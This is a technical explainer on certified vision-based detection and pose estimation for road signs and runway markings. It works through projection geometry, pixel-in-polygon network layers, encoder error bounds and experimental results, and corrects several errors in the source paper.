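# Certified detection of a road sign from an unknown camera pose

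## What a certified sign detector has to guarantee

A certified detector is a program that reports whether a known object appears in a camera image, with a mathematical proof that its reports are correct under stated conditions. The proof gives stronger assurance than the usual method of running a detector on many photographs and counting the errors. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) gives the main published construction of such a detector for flat objects such as road signs and runway markings.

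Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a stop sign. Its computer has an image from the front camera and the exact shape of a stop sign, but not the camera's pose relative to the sign. The pose consists of six numbers, three for the camera's position and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) for its orientation. The octagon looks small from 40 metres and large from 5, and it looks narrower from the side.

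The camera's properties also affect the image, but they stay fixed and an engineer can measure them beforehand. These intrinsic parameters are the focal length, the number of pixel rows and columns, and the point where the optical axis meets the sensor. Santa Cruz and colleagues assume this point is the centre of the image. Their camera has 640 × 480 pixels, each 15 micrometres wide, and a focal length of 8 millimetres, or about 533 pixel widths. Moving the camera sideways by 1/533 of a metre, a little under 2 millimetres, therefore shifts the image of an object one metre away by one pixel.

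A guarantee applies to a pose region, a bounded set of poses fixed in advance, because no useful proof can cover every pose. From a kilometre away a stop sign fills less than one pixel, and from behind its face isn't visible. For a slow-vehicle sign of 14 by 16 inches, Santa Cruz and colleagues chose a region 900 millimetres wide and 730 high, at distances from 350 to 1,500 millimetres. Within this region, the three angles may differ from a nominal view by at most 45, 20 and 16 degrees, and by less when several change at once. These are laboratory distances, and a car that has to brake for a sign would need a region tens of metres deep.

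The target is the flat object that the detector looks for. Its model is a finite set of convex polygons (polygons without dents) in one plane. The paper's example of a stop sign uses eight polygons that together form a non-convex shape. Everything else in the scene, such as trees, other signs and the road, is clutter. Images are black and white, and each pixel is 1 or 0.

### The detection problem

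Write Ξ for the pose region and C(ξ) for the ideal image of the target from pose ξ, with no clutter in view. Santa Cruz and colleagues compute C with a geometric generative model, a network whose weights come from geometry instead of training. Their Problem 4 asks for a detector D that takes an image I and satisfies

D(I) = "present" if some pose ξ in Ξ has C(ξ) = I, and D(I) = "absent" otherwise.

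The reachable set is the set of all images C(ξ) for ξ in the region. Problem 4 is therefore to determine whether a given image belongs to this set.

As a toy example, suppose a camera has one row of six pixels and the target appears as a bar two pixels wide. The only unknown is the position of the bar's left end, which may be anywhere from 0 to 2 pixel widths from the left edge of the row. A pixel has the value 1 when the bar covers its centre and 0 otherwise (the bar includes its left end and excludes its right). Positions up to 0.5 give the image 110000, positions above 0.5 and up to 1.5 give 011000, and the remaining positions give 001100. The infinitely many positions therefore produce only three of the 64 possible images. The correct detector returns "present" for those three and "absent" for the other 61.

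The reachable set of a real camera is finite for the same reason, but it is too large to write down by hand. A 640 × 480 camera has 307,200 pixels and so 2 to the power of 307,200 possible black-and-white images. Santa Cruz and colleagues placed a grid over the region for the slow-vehicle sign, with steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. The whole sign was in view at 1.58 million of the grid's poses, and each of these produced a different image.

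The wording of Problem 4 contains a slip that the paper does not discuss. It defines I as an image that the ideal camera captured from some pose in the region, with no clutter. Every such image belongs to the reachable set, so a detector that always answered "present" would solve the problem. The problem is nontrivial only if I can be any black-and-white image, and the paper's detector does accept any image as input. The rest of the analysis uses this wider reading.

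### Misses and false detections

A detector can fail by reporting "absent" when the target is in view (a miss) or "present" when it is not (a false detection). In Problem 4, "in view" means that the image belongs to the reachable set. Santa Cruz and colleagues call the absence of misses completeness and the absence of false detections soundness, and claim both in a single theorem.

Guaranteeing only no misses or only no false detections is worthless, since a detector that always answers "present" never misses and one that always answers "absent" never raises a false detection. Let R be the reachable set and A the set of images for which the detector answers "present". The detector has no misses if A contains all of R and no false detections if A contains nothing outside R, so a detector with both properties has A exactly equal to R. A miss can send the car through the junction without stopping,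 while a false detection makes it brake unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the traffic behind.

Equality is hard to guarantee because computing an exact reachable set is intractable for deep networks in general. Many methods instead compute an enclosure, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and may be larger. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) give the example of the sine of an angle x between 30 and 90 degrees, for which the exact reachable set is the interval from 0.5 to 1. They replace the sine with the line 0.4851x + 0.2981, with x in radians, and calculate that the line is never wrong by more than 0.0602. Allowing for that error in both directions gives an enclosure from about 0.49 to 1.12, which contains all the true values but also values above 1, which no sine can take.

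An enclosure of images can also contain unreachable ones. The toy camera has three reachable images. Each of the first four pixels is 1 in at least one of them, and the last two pixels are never 1. The set of all images whose 1s lie among the first four pixels is therefore an enclosure. It holds 16 images, 13 of them unreachable, including the completely blank image. A detector that answered "present" for the whole enclosure would never miss the bar, but it would also report a bar in the blank image.

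Sampling makes the opposite error, because it can omit genuine images. Suppose an engineer computes the images only for bar positions 0 and 2 and has the detector accept those two. Both are genuine, so the detector cannot make a false detection, but it misses every bar that produces 011000. A list of sampled images can therefore prove that there are no false detections, while an enclosure can prove that there are no misses. To prove both, a method has to show that its enclosure contains only genuine images or that its list contains all of them.

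### One image against a whole region

Most proofs about neural networks concern a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given image. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021 edition) gives the general form of a correctness property: for any input of a certain kind, the network produces an output of a certain kind. It illustrates this with a handwritten 7, the same 7 made brighter, and the same 7 with a dot in one corner, for which local robustness is the natural property.

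Local robustness falls short of what the car needs in two ways. The first is that it does not guarantee a correct answer. Yang and Rinard (2019) point out in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* that only the image at the centre has a specified correct answer, because a person labelled it. A network that wrongly answers "absent" for that image and all its neighbours is still robust. The approaching car has only a new, unlabelled image from an unknown pose, and the guarantee must already hold for that image.

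The other shortfall is coverage. A "small change" in this setting usually means a small change in pixel values, but a small change of pose can alter many pixels. Suppose a square sign fills 100 × 100 pixels. If the camera moves sideways enough to shift the image by one pixel, 100 pixels switch on along one edge and 100 switch off along the opposite edge. At a distance of one metre, the camera above does this after moving less than 2 millimetres. A proof that covers changes to any 50 pixels of the original image therefore does not cover the shifted one. A pose region contains a six-dimensional continuum of such shifts, rotations and changes of size.

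A guarantee for the whole region requires a link between poses and images, because nobody can specify in raw pixels what makes a picture a view of a stop sign. *Generate and Verify* (2020) therefore puts a decoder, a function from the configuration of the scene to the image, in front of the network under examination. The proof then covers infinitely many configurations at once. The decoder is a trained network, so any errors it makes in drawing the scene carry over into the proof. Yang and Rinard instead calculate the images from the geometry of the scene. They specify a state space (all relevant states of the world) and an observation process (the camera), and they call an image feasible if some state in the space can produce it.

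Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification is still limited to local robustness. Earlier work by Yang and Rinard is a modest exception. This work covers an idealised road and a camera with two unknowns, its sideways offset and its viewing angle. Yang and Rinard also considered the question in Problem 4, whether an arbitrary image is feasible, and knew of no tractable method for answering it in their own road scene.

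Yang and Rinard divided their two-dimensional state space into 960,000 cells. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two unknowns and by 64 with six. For the slow-vehicle sign, halving the grid's steps to 25 millimetres and 2.5 degrees would increase the number of poses from 1.58 million to roughly 100 million.

However fine the grid, almost every pose lies between its points. Testing on sampled images leaves most of these poses unchecked, so it gives only a bound on how often the detector fails. A proof has to cover the poses between the points, and it usually does this with a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving a function's input by a distance d moves its output by at most L times d. For example, a corner of the sign 0.2 metres to the side of the optical axis, at a distance Z between 1 and 1.5 metres, appears 533 × 0.2 / Z pixels from the centre of the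 image. This offset changes fastest at Z = 1, at about 107 pixels per metre, so L = 107 is large enough. If an engineer calculates the corner's position at distances one centimetre apart, every distance in between is within 5 millimetres of a calculated one, so the corner is within 0.54 pixels of a calculated position.

Functions that jump have no Lipschitz constant. Rounding to the nearest whole number sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, so inputs 0.002 apart give outputs 1 apart, and L would have to be at least 500. As the two inputs get closer to 0.5 from either side, the required L grows without limit. A proof therefore has to treat the position of a corner, which varies smoothly with the pose, separately from the value of a pixel, which jumps between 0 and 1.

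### What the formal statement leaves out

Problem 4 is a statement about images, and it leaves out several things that matter on a road. The pose region contains only poses from which the camera sees the whole target. If the edge of the picture cuts off a corner of the sign, or a branch hides part of it, the image may match no pose in the region. "Absent" is then the correct answer by definition, although a driver would call it a miss. Problem 4 also leaves out clutter. A single stray pixel can take an image out of the reachable set, and real street scenes contain far more clutter than that.

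The ideal image depends only on the target, the pose and the intrinsic parameters. It does not depend on colour, so the red of a stop sign cannot help to distinguish it from a white octagon. It does not depend on lighting either, although glare, shadow or fog can change which pixels of a real picture become 1. Ladner and colleagues, who use a similar camera model, list similar limits for their own work. Their method assumes that the target is clearly visible and that the image contains a single object, and bad weather or tampering with the sign can break these assumptions. Santa Cruz and colleagues extend their basic guarantee to a limited number of wrong pixels and, under further conditions, to clutter. A large obstacle in front of the sign, or a change of light across the whole picture, can exceed what these extensions allow.

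"Absent" means only that no pose in the pose region would give the image, so a sign may still be present. If the region ends at 50 metres and the sign stands at 60, "absent" is correct unless some nearer pose gives the same image.

The word "present" has a corresponding weakness. A sign 0.75 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres spans 533 × 0.75 / 30, or about 13 pixels. A printed copy 7.5 centimetres wide at 3 metres spans the same number, and since all its proportions agree, the two images are identical and no detector that receives only the image can distinguish them. In their theorem, Santa Cruz and colleagues express the absence of false detections by saying that the target is present. But a match between images establishes only that some pose in the region would produce this picture if a real sign stood there. To conclude that there is an actual sign at the junction, we must also assume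 that nothing else in front of the camera has the same outline.

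## Computing the image a sign makes from a given pose

A certified detector compares the camera's picture with ideal images of the target, so it needs a way to compute the ideal image C(ξ) for any pose ξ. Santa Cruz and colleagues use a geometric generative model that projects the corners of the sign onto the camera's sensor, finds the pixels inside each projected polygon, and then combines the polygons into one picture. An engineer supplies a text file with the coordinates of the corners, the list of polygons and the rule for combining them. This file and the camera's intrinsic parameters determine every weight of the model.

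### Projecting the corners

The sign lies in the plane z = 0 of its own coordinate frame, so each corner has the form (a, b, 0). To find where a corner is relative to the camera, the model multiplies it by a rotation matrix R and then adds the vector T = (x, y, z):

corner in the camera's frame = R · corner + T.

The matrix R is the product of three rotations, applied in the order roll, pitch, yaw. Because the camera's z axis points along its line of sight, roll alone tips the top of the sign towards or away from the camera, pitch alone turns the sign sideways, and yaw alone rotates it in the plane of the picture. Ladner and colleagues multiply the rotations in the opposite order, so the same three angles can describe a different orientation in their work.

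The coordinates (x, y, z) give the position of the sign's origin in the camera's frame, because the formula adds T after the rotation. Santa Cruz and colleagues describe them as the camera's position, but the camera's position in the sign's frame is −R⁻¹T. Anyone who knows the angles can convert one position into the other.

The projection follows the pinhole model, in which all light enters the camera through a single point. A corner at (X, Y, Z) in the camera's frame then appears at

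column = f · X / Z + w/2, row = f · Y / Z + h/2,

where f is the focal length in pixel widths and w and h are the width and height of the image in pixels. The intrinsic matrix K, with rows (f, 0, w/2), (0, f, h/2) and (0, 0, 1), produces both numbers at once. Multiplying it by (X, Y, Z) gives three values, and dividing the first two by the third gives the column and the row.

In this example, a rectangular sign 60 centimetres wide and 30 high is centred 82 centimetres straight ahead of the camera. The camera is the one from the paper, with f = 533.33, w = 640 and h = 480. The pitch is about 36.9 degrees, with sine 0.6 and cosine 0.8, and the other two angles are zero. The rotation sends a corner (a, b, 0) to (0.8a, b, −0.6a). In the sign's frame, the camera is 49 centimetres to one side and 66 centimetres from the sign's plane.

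| Corner | On the sign (m) | In the camera's frame (m) | In the image (column, row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.3, −0.15, 0) | (−0.24, −0.15, 1.00) | (192, 160) |
| B | (0.3, −0.15, 0) | (0.24, −0.15, 0.64) | (520, 115) |
| C | (0.3, 0.15, 0) | (0.24, 0.15, 0.64) | (520, 365) |
| D | (−0.3, 0.15, 0) | (−0.24, 0.15, 1.00) | (192, 320) |

For corner B, the intrinsic matrix gives (332.8, 73.6, 0.64), and division by 0.64 gives column 520 and row 115. The rectangle's image is a trapezium whose near side, from B to C, is 250 pixels long and whose far side is 160.

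### Testing a pixel

The sign has infinitely many points between its corners, so the model does not project them one by one. Instead it tests each pixel against each edge of the projected polygon. For an edge from corner P to corner Q and a pixel S, it computes the cross product of the vector from P to Q and the vector from P to S:

(Qx − Px)(Sy − Py) − (Qy − Py)(Sx − Px).

This number is positive when S lies on one side of the line through P and Q, negative when S lies on the other side, and zero when S lies on the line. A pixel is inside a convex polygon when the number has the same sign for every edge, taken in order around the polygon. That sign depends on the direction in which the corners run in the picture. The test fails for shapes with a dent, because some interior points lie on the wrong side of an edge at the dent, so the target model splits a sign into convex pieces.

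The table below gives the results for two pixels in the example. The pixel (400, 200) lies inside the trapezium, and (300, 120) lies outside it, about 25 rows beyond the slanting edge from A to B.

| Edge | Pixel (400, 200) | Pixel (300, 120) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 22,480 | −8,260 |
| B to C | 30,000 | 55,000 |
| C to D | 48,720 | 70,460 |
| D to A | 33,280 | 17,280 |
| Sum of absolute values | 134,480 | 151,000 |
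| Absolute value of the sum | 134,480 | 134,480 |

The paper's expanded formula for the cross product has a sign error in its constant term. It adds Qx·Py − Qy·Px, but multiplying out the brackets above gives the negative of this. For the interior pixel, the printed formula gives 144,720 for the edge from A to B and −230,000 for the edge from B to C. The signs differ, so the pixel would wrongly stay dark. The paper's rendered images agree with the projected corners, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

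### Turning the test into network layers

The last two rows of the table give the step that allows the test to be built into a network. The sum of several numbers' absolute values equals the absolute value of their sum exactly when no two of the numbers have opposite signs. If some are positive and others negative, they cancel at least partly when added, so the absolute value of their sum is smaller than the sum of their absolute values.

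A standard network can compute absolute values with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of their input and zero. Feeding a number a into one unit and −a into another gives two outputs that add up to |a|. For −8,260 the two outputs are 0 and 8,260. For a polygon with n corners, the model has four layers at each pixel:

1. The first layer computes the n cross products.
2. The second has 2n + 2 ReLUs, a pair for each cross product and one more pair for their sum.
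3. The third adds up the pairs to give the two quantities in the last rows of the table.
4. The fourth outputs 1 if the two quantities are equal and 0 otherwise.

Each cross product is twice the area of the triangle between an edge and the pixel, with a plus or minus sign. The absolute value of their sum is always twice the area of the polygon, wherever the pixel is, so it is the same for both pixels in the example. The test therefore compares the total area of the triangles with the area of the polygon. For the outside pixel, the total is too large by 16,520, which is twice the 8,260 of the edge with the wrong sign.

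The paper is slightly inconsistent about pixels exactly on an edge, where one of the cross products is zero. The layers accept such a pixel because a zero changes neither sum. The paper's earlier formula rejects it, because that formula requires all the signs to be equal and treats zero as a sign of its own. In the example, the two rules disagree on 412 pixels, which are all the pixels on the two upright sides of the trapezium. Few poses put the corners at whole-number positions like these, but a detector that looks for an exact match has to use one rule throughout. The layers follow the paper's definition of the image, which counts the edge as part of the polygon.

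If the sign in the example moves very slightly to the left, its right-hand edge leaves column 520 and all 251 lit pixels in that column go dark at once. ReLUs and weighted sums alone cannot produce this jump, because they always give a continuous function. The jump comes from the equality test in the fourth layer. Santa Cruz and colleagues call this layer a ReLU with a threshold, but it is not a ReLU in the usual sense.

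### Combining the polygons

The third stage works on each pixel separately and uses the logical operations OR, AND and XOR. With pixel values of 0 and 1, these need only sums, maxima and minima:

- I OR J = min(1, I + J) lights a pixel that lies in at least one polygon.
- I AND J = max(0, I + J − 1) lights a pixel that lies in both.
- I XOR J = (I OR J) AND NOT (I AND J), with NOT I = 1 − I, lights a pixel that lies in exactly one.

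OR joins pieces into a larger shape, and XOR can cut holes. The digit 0, for instance, is an outer polygon XORed with a smaller one inside it.

The slow-vehicle sign consists of two polygons with nine corners in all. Six corners belong to its outline, a triangle with the tips cut off, and the other three belong to the second polygon, presumably the triangle inside the sign's border. The runway markings consist of 19 rectangles with 76 corners.

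### Why the renderer has the form of a network

An ordinary graphics program could produce the same images, as Santa Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. They use the network form because they want a single function, with explicit operations and parameters, for every later step: generating training images, checking whether different poses give the same image, and computing reachable sets.

The idea comes from *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), in which Santa Cruz and Shoukry studied aircraft that land by camera. They wanted to join a model of the camera to the network that steers the aircraft and verify both together. Tools for verifying ReLU networks already existed, so they needed to express the camera model as a ReLU network too. But a ReLU network can represent only functions made of flat pieces, and projection divides by the distance Z, which gives a curved function. They therefore moved the projection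 into a separate change of coordinates in front of the network.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) used this structure in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*. Their camera had four unknowns, and their target was the two border lines of a runway. Their network checked whether two numbers a and b have the same sign by computing |a| + |b| − |a + b|, which is zero exactly when they do. They used bounds on the network's derivatives to work out which pixels stay dark for every pose in a small region.

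The network form is less necessary in the 2026 version. A tool for ReLU networks cannot process the whole model, because its first stage contains sines, cosines and divisions, and its cross products multiply one corner coordinate by another. The reachable sets come from rendering the sign at many separate poses. An ordinary renderer would work equally well for this if it used the same rule for pixels on an edge and someone could prove how fast its images change with the pose. Ladner and colleagues apply the camera equations directly to sets of poses, without any ReLU layers.

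### Speed and accuracy

In their first experiment, Santa Cruz and colleagues built one model for the slow-vehicle sign and one for the runway markings. They timed 5,000 renderings at each of six image sizes.

| Image size (pixels) | Slow-vehicle sign (ms) | Runway markings (ms) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 100 | 3.45 | 30.71 | 14.1 |
| 160 × 120 | 3.46 | 30.56 | 14.8 |
| 320 × 240 | 3.48 | 30.82 | 20.0 |
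| 640 × 480 | 3.48 | 30.64 | 41.3 |
| 1280 × 960 | 6.62 | 58.72 | 125.5 |
| 1920 × 1440 | 13.22 | 114.43 | 277.0 |

Image size hardly affects the computation time up to 640 × 480 pixels, probably because the hardware processes the pixels in parallel and most of the time is fixed overhead. The number of edges matters more. The runway markings have 8.4 times as many edges as the sign and take almost nine times as long.

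These times matter only before deployment, since the car never runs the renderer to estimate a pose, but they limit how fine a grid of poses an engineer can use. At 3.48 milliseconds per image, rendering the 1.58 million grid poses of the slow-vehicle sign takes about an hour and a half. Halving all the grid steps would raise this to about four days. The runway grid has 5.8 million poses and takes about two days at its current step sizes.

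The published network sizes are slightly too low, though the error doesn't affect the images. Santa Cruz and colleagues give 6,144,000 units in the absolute-value layer for the sign and 47,308,800 for the runway markings, or 20 and 154 per pixel. These totals include only one pair of units for the sum of the cross products, but each polygon needs its own pair. The correct numbers are 22 and 190 per pixel, or about 6.8 and 58.4 million in total.

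To check the images, the authors compared them with the analytic projection, in which they applied the pinhole equations to the corners alone. The mean deviation was below one pixel for both targets at every image size, and they attribute it to rounding. They argue that the two computations are independent because the model tests pixels against edges and never calculates a corner. But the model's first stage projects the corners with the same equations, so a mistake in the rotation or the focal length would shift both results equally, and the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison is good evidence for the pixel test but provides little evidence about the geometry of the camera.

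The second check compares the model's images with real photographs. For the slow-vehicle sign, Santa Cruz and colleagues compared images from the 640 × 480 model with camera images taken from the same poses, which they had measured with a motion-capture system. They report a close resemblance, with a maximum distance of about 3 pixels at the corners. Read literally, their wording compares the model's corners with the model's own image, but the context suggests a comparison with the camera image. The distance falls below one pixel at 60 × 45, but this does not show greater accuracy, because pixels at that resolution are more than ten times as wide and 3 of the small pixels span only about 0.3 of a large one.

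Three pixels correspond to less than 6 millimetres at a distance of one metre, which is good agreement for a laboratory set-up but still far from the exact match that the basic detector requires. At one metre the slow-vehicle sign is about 190 pixels high, so shifting its whole filled outline sideways by 3 pixels changes about 1,140 pixels. Any guarantee for real pictures therefore depends on the noise budget, the largest number of wrong pixels that the proof tolerates.

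### Images from an event camera

The real images came from an event camera. An ordinary camera records the brightness of every pixel at fixed intervals, while each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal, called an event, only when its brightness changes. *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* (2020) explains that the output is a continuous stream of events. This stream has to be converted into an image before the detector can use it.

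Santa Cruz and colleagues collected the events of each 100-millisecond window into a frame and averaged ten such frames. They then converted the average to black and white with Otsu's method, which chooses the threshold that best separates the values into two groups, and deleted connected patches of pixels below a minimum size to remove scattered noise. The result is a binary image in which 1 means, roughly, that enough events occurred at that pixel. The geometric generative model does not represent individual events or their timing.

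A moving event camera mainly registers edges, because a pixel's brightness changes when an edge passes over it. A sign's evenly coloured interior produces few events, and none of the processing steps fills it in, whereas the polygon test fills the interior completely. An engineer can reduce the mismatch by using XOR to model only the sign's border, but the width of the edges in an event image also depends on the motion. Ladner and colleagues, who used the same type of camera and sign, address the problem by assuming that noise may switch off pixels inside the sign but never along its edges.

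Santa Cruz and colleagues, like Santa Cruz and Shoukry in 2023, report 25 frames per second for a separate recording of the runway target. Frames at that rate are 40 milliseconds apart, so they cannot come from non-overlapping 100-millisecond windows. Either the windows overlapped or the runway frames went through a different procedure.

### The step from colour to black and white

The guarantees apply only to binary images, but a car's front camera normally produces colour pictures, so an earlier step must decide which pixels count as 1. Whether a fixed threshold for red worked would depend on the light and the age of the paint. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that a trained network such as SAM, which outlines objects in photographs, could outline the target. Their error bound for the pose would then apply whenever the outline stayed within the noise budget. The proof does not ensure that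 it does, so the least certain step would again be a trained network without a guarantee.

The camera model is also simpler than a car's camera. It omits lens distortion, and a distortion of 1 percent shifts a point by 3 pixels if the point is 300 pixels from the centre. The model also tests a single point in each pixel, while a real pixel averages the light over its whole area. Where an edge of the sign crosses a pixel, applying the threshold to that average can give a different value from the model's.

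Fitting the car with an event camera would avoid the conversion from colour. *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera* shows that such cameras can work in traffic. It introduces a large public set of driving recordings at 1280 × 720 pixels and a trained detector that was about as accurate as standard detectors for ordinary frames, but it does not prove the detector correct. The laboratory procedure for making frames would be too slow for a moving car. It uses ten separate windows of 100 milliseconds, or one second in total, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in that time. A sign 0.75 metres wide that starts 30 metres away would grow from 13 to 25 pixels wide while the camera collected events for a single image.

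## Bounding the unknown pose from the image

Santa Cruz and colleagues first estimate the pose, then compare the camera's picture only with ideal images from poses near the estimate. Comparing it with the ideal image from every pose in the region would be simplest, but this takes too long on the road, since even the coarse grid for the slow-vehicle sign has 1.58 million poses.

The encoder, a trained network, estimates the six numbers of the pose from an image, which takes roughly 0.65 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Like any trained network, it makes errors, so a proof can use its estimate only with a certified radius, a distance r such that the true pose always lies within r of the estimate. The detector can then ignore all poses farther away without risking a miss. Theorem 1 of the paper gives a formula for r, and the later proof that the detector never misses relies on it.

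### Training and testing the encoder

In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Santa Cruz and colleagues reverse the order, starting with a geometric generative model as the decoder. The encoder then has to recover the pose from the image.

Each training step renders an image from a random pose in the region and gives it to the encoder. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the distance between the estimated pose and the true one. The renderer can supply as many images as needed, each with an exactly known pose, so training requires no photographs or manual labels.

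After training, an engineer places a grid with spacing η over the pose region, renders the image at every grid pose and records the encoder's largest error, ε. The paper's printed algorithm has two mistakes here. It sets the number of grid poses to η⁶, as if η were the number of steps per axis, and it computes the encoder's Lipschitz constant before training, although the theorem needs the constant for the trained network.

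That constant limits how far the estimate can move when the image changes. The distance between two binary images is the square root of the number of pixels in which they differ, so images that differ in 100 pixels are 10 apart. For a network of weighted sums and ReLUs, an engineer can find a valid constant by taking the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance and multiplying these factors together, because a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The result is often much larger than necessary. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that regularisation during training, which penalises large weights, can reduce it.

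### Poses that share an image

The encoder gives only one estimate per image. If two poses a distance D apart produce the same image, the estimate must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them, and no better training can change this. Some sharing is unavoidable with a finite number of possible images. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore assume a property called δ-identifiability:

if C(ξ₁) = C(ξ₂), then ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖ ≤ δ, for all poses ξ₁ and ξ₂ in the region.

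Here ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖ is the distance between the two poses. For the toy camera with six pixels, δ is 1 pixel width, the length of the longest range of bar positions that produce the same image.

A symmetric sign can make δ very large. Turning a stop sign by 45 degrees in its own plane leaves the octagon unchanged, so a camera directly in front of it gets the same image at yaw angles of −22.5 and +22.5 degrees. If the region includes both angles, δ is at least 45 degrees, and every estimator is wrong by at least 22.5 degrees for one of the two poses. The slow-vehicle sign's equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. Each angle range in that sign's pose region is at most 90 degrees wide, so the region excludes these repeated views.

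Distance produces a less obvious ambiguity, which matters for a car. Suppose a stop sign 0.75 metres wide stands 30 metres ahead, turned sideways by 20 degrees. Its nearer vertical edge is about 5.55 pixels long in the image and its farther one about 5.50. Turning the sign 20 degrees the other way swaps these lengths but moves no corner of the outline by more than about 0.06 pixels. The two images are identical unless a pixel's centre lies in one of the narrow gaps between the outlines. When they are identical, δ is at least 40 degrees, although the sign's position may still be easy to estimate. A pose region that extends far enough ahead for braking would therefore allow only a weak guarantee for the angles, unless it excluded one of the two directions of tilt.

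### Deriving the error bound

Theorem 1 states that the encoder's error is never larger than

(δ + η)(L_decoder · L_encoder + 1) + ε

for any pose in the region, as long as the target is the only object in the image. L_decoder and L_encoder are the Lipschitz constants of the two networks.

Let ξ be the true pose, ξ′ the nearest grid pose, and E the encoder. The error is the distance from the estimate E(C(ξ)) to ξ. The triangle inequality says that a direct route is never longer than a detour, here one through the estimate at the grid pose and the grid pose itself:

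‖E(C(ξ)) − ξ‖ ≤ ‖E(C(ξ)) − E(C(ξ′))‖ + ‖E(C(ξ′)) − ξ′‖ + ‖ξ′ − ξ‖.

The last term is at most η, because the grid has a pose within η of ξ. The middle term is the encoder's error at a grid pose, so it is at most ε. For the remaining term, the proof applies the two Lipschitz constants in turn:

‖E(C(ξ)) − E(C(ξ′))‖ ≤ L_encoder · ‖C(ξ) − C(ξ′)‖ ≤ L_encoder · L_decoder · ‖ξ − ξ′‖.

Adding the three terms gives η(L_decoder · L_encoder + 1) + ε, which is already a bound and does not involve δ. Santa Cruz and colleagues introduce δ by replacing ξ with the worst pose within δ of it. That pose can be δ + η away from ξ′, so the Lipschitz term grows to L_decoder · L_encoder · (δ + η). They then add another δ so that δ + η factors out.

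The replacement is valid because the true pose is one of the poses within δ, but it only makes the bound larger. The argument above does not use δ-identifiability. If two grid poses far apart share an image, the encoder is wrong about one of them, and ε includes that error. An engineer who could establish both Lipschitz constants could therefore leave δ out.

The claim that some grid pose lies within η of the true pose may fail at the edge of the region. At the centre of a grid cell with sides of 50 millimetres, the nearest grid position is 43 millimetres away, which is within η. But the grid contains only poses from which the whole sign is in view. When the sign almost touches the edge of the picture, the nearest grid poses may cut off a corner of the sign and so be left out of the test, and the next nearest may be more than η away. Adding test poses along the edge of the region would fix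 this.

### The bounds for the sign and the runway

Experiment 2 applies the theorem to the slow-vehicle sign and to a 30 by 10 centimetre model of runway markings. Santa Cruz and colleagues test each encoder on the grid of poses described earlier. They set L_decoder to 1, and set δ to 0 because all the grid images differ.

They also publish the percentage by which each bound exceeds the largest error on the grid. Dividing by these percentages gives the values of ε in the table.

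| | Largest grid error ε | Certified bound | Share of the bound due to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, position | 375 mm | 433.68 mm | 87% |
| Sign, angles | 16.0° | 21.81° | 73% |
| Runway, position | 1,962 mm | 2,033 mm | 97% |
| Runway, angles | 24.5° | 31.45° | 78% |

Measured error makes up most of every bound. For the sign's position, only 58 millimetres come from extending the bound to poses between those on the grid. With a grid spacing of 50 millimetres, the formula gives this amount if the product of the two Lipschitz constants is about 0.166, so the spacing contributes 50 millimetres and the product about 8. The angles, with a spacing of 5 degrees, give the same product. In an earlier version of the paper, the product is 6.45 and measured error is again most of the bound, at 0.84 out of 0.91.

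A finer grid would therefore help little. Halving the spacing would reduce the sign's bound by about 29 millimetres but would require 64 times as many test images. Reducing ε requires a more accurate encoder.

The bounds are loose for practical use. The box around the sign's pose region measures 900 by 730 by 1,150 millimetres, so always guessing the box's centre, without using the image, would give an error of at most 816 millimetres. The encoder roughly halves this maximum error. When its estimate lies in the middle of the region, the detector still has to search all poses within both certified bounds, which fill about 15 percent of the six-dimensional box of positions and angles. They probably fill a larger share of the actual region, which leaves out many of the box's corners.

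Typical errors are much smaller. On 20,000 sampled poses of the sign, the median error was 57.3 millimetres and 1.72 degrees, and the largest was 339.3 millimetres and 11.54 degrees. For the runway, 10,000 poses gave medians of 127.7 millimetres and 2.51 degrees and maxima of 1,613.3 millimetres and 17.83 degrees. No error exceeded its certified bound, but the larger grids contained worse cases than these samples. For example, the worst position error on the runway grid was 349 millimetres above the largest in the sample.

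### Comparison with classical solvers

Experiment 3 compares the encoder with established geometric methods. A perspective-n-point solver matches corners in the picture to corners of the known shape and calculates the pose that best explains the matches. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested three of these solvers (EPnP, P3P and IPPE), as well as IPPE with RANSAC, which discards inconsistent matches. They also tested homography decomposition, which derives the pose from the overall distortion of the plane. They count a pose as resolved if the method's estimate lies inside the pose region, and compute errors only over resolved poses.

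| Slow-vehicle sign | Poses resolved | Median position error | Worst position error | Worst angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 100% | 57.3 mm | 339.3 mm | 11.54° |
| EPnP | 81.8% | 4.9 mm | 564.3 mm | 81.99° |
| P3P | 70.3% | 10.5 mm | 264.8 mm | 74.49° |
| IPPE | 85.9% | 3.8 mm | 79.4 mm | 78.95° |
| IPPE with RANSAC | 83.7% | 3.7 mm | 119.4 mm | 66.48° |
| Homography | 11.4% | 532.9 mm | 1,136.2 mm | 21.43° |

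The encoder always gives an answer and never gets the orientation badly wrong, but the best classical solvers locate the sign about 15 times more precisely on the poses they resolve. On the runway, the perspective-n-point solvers resolved between 49.2 and 93.9 percent of the poses, depending on the solver and on how the program matched the points, and homography decomposition resolved none. The encoder's worst angle error was 17.83 degrees, while those of the other methods ranged from 21.5 to 31.88 degrees. When the camera is farther away, neighbouring stripes merge in the image, and the program found a median of 12 separate shapes where the model has 19.

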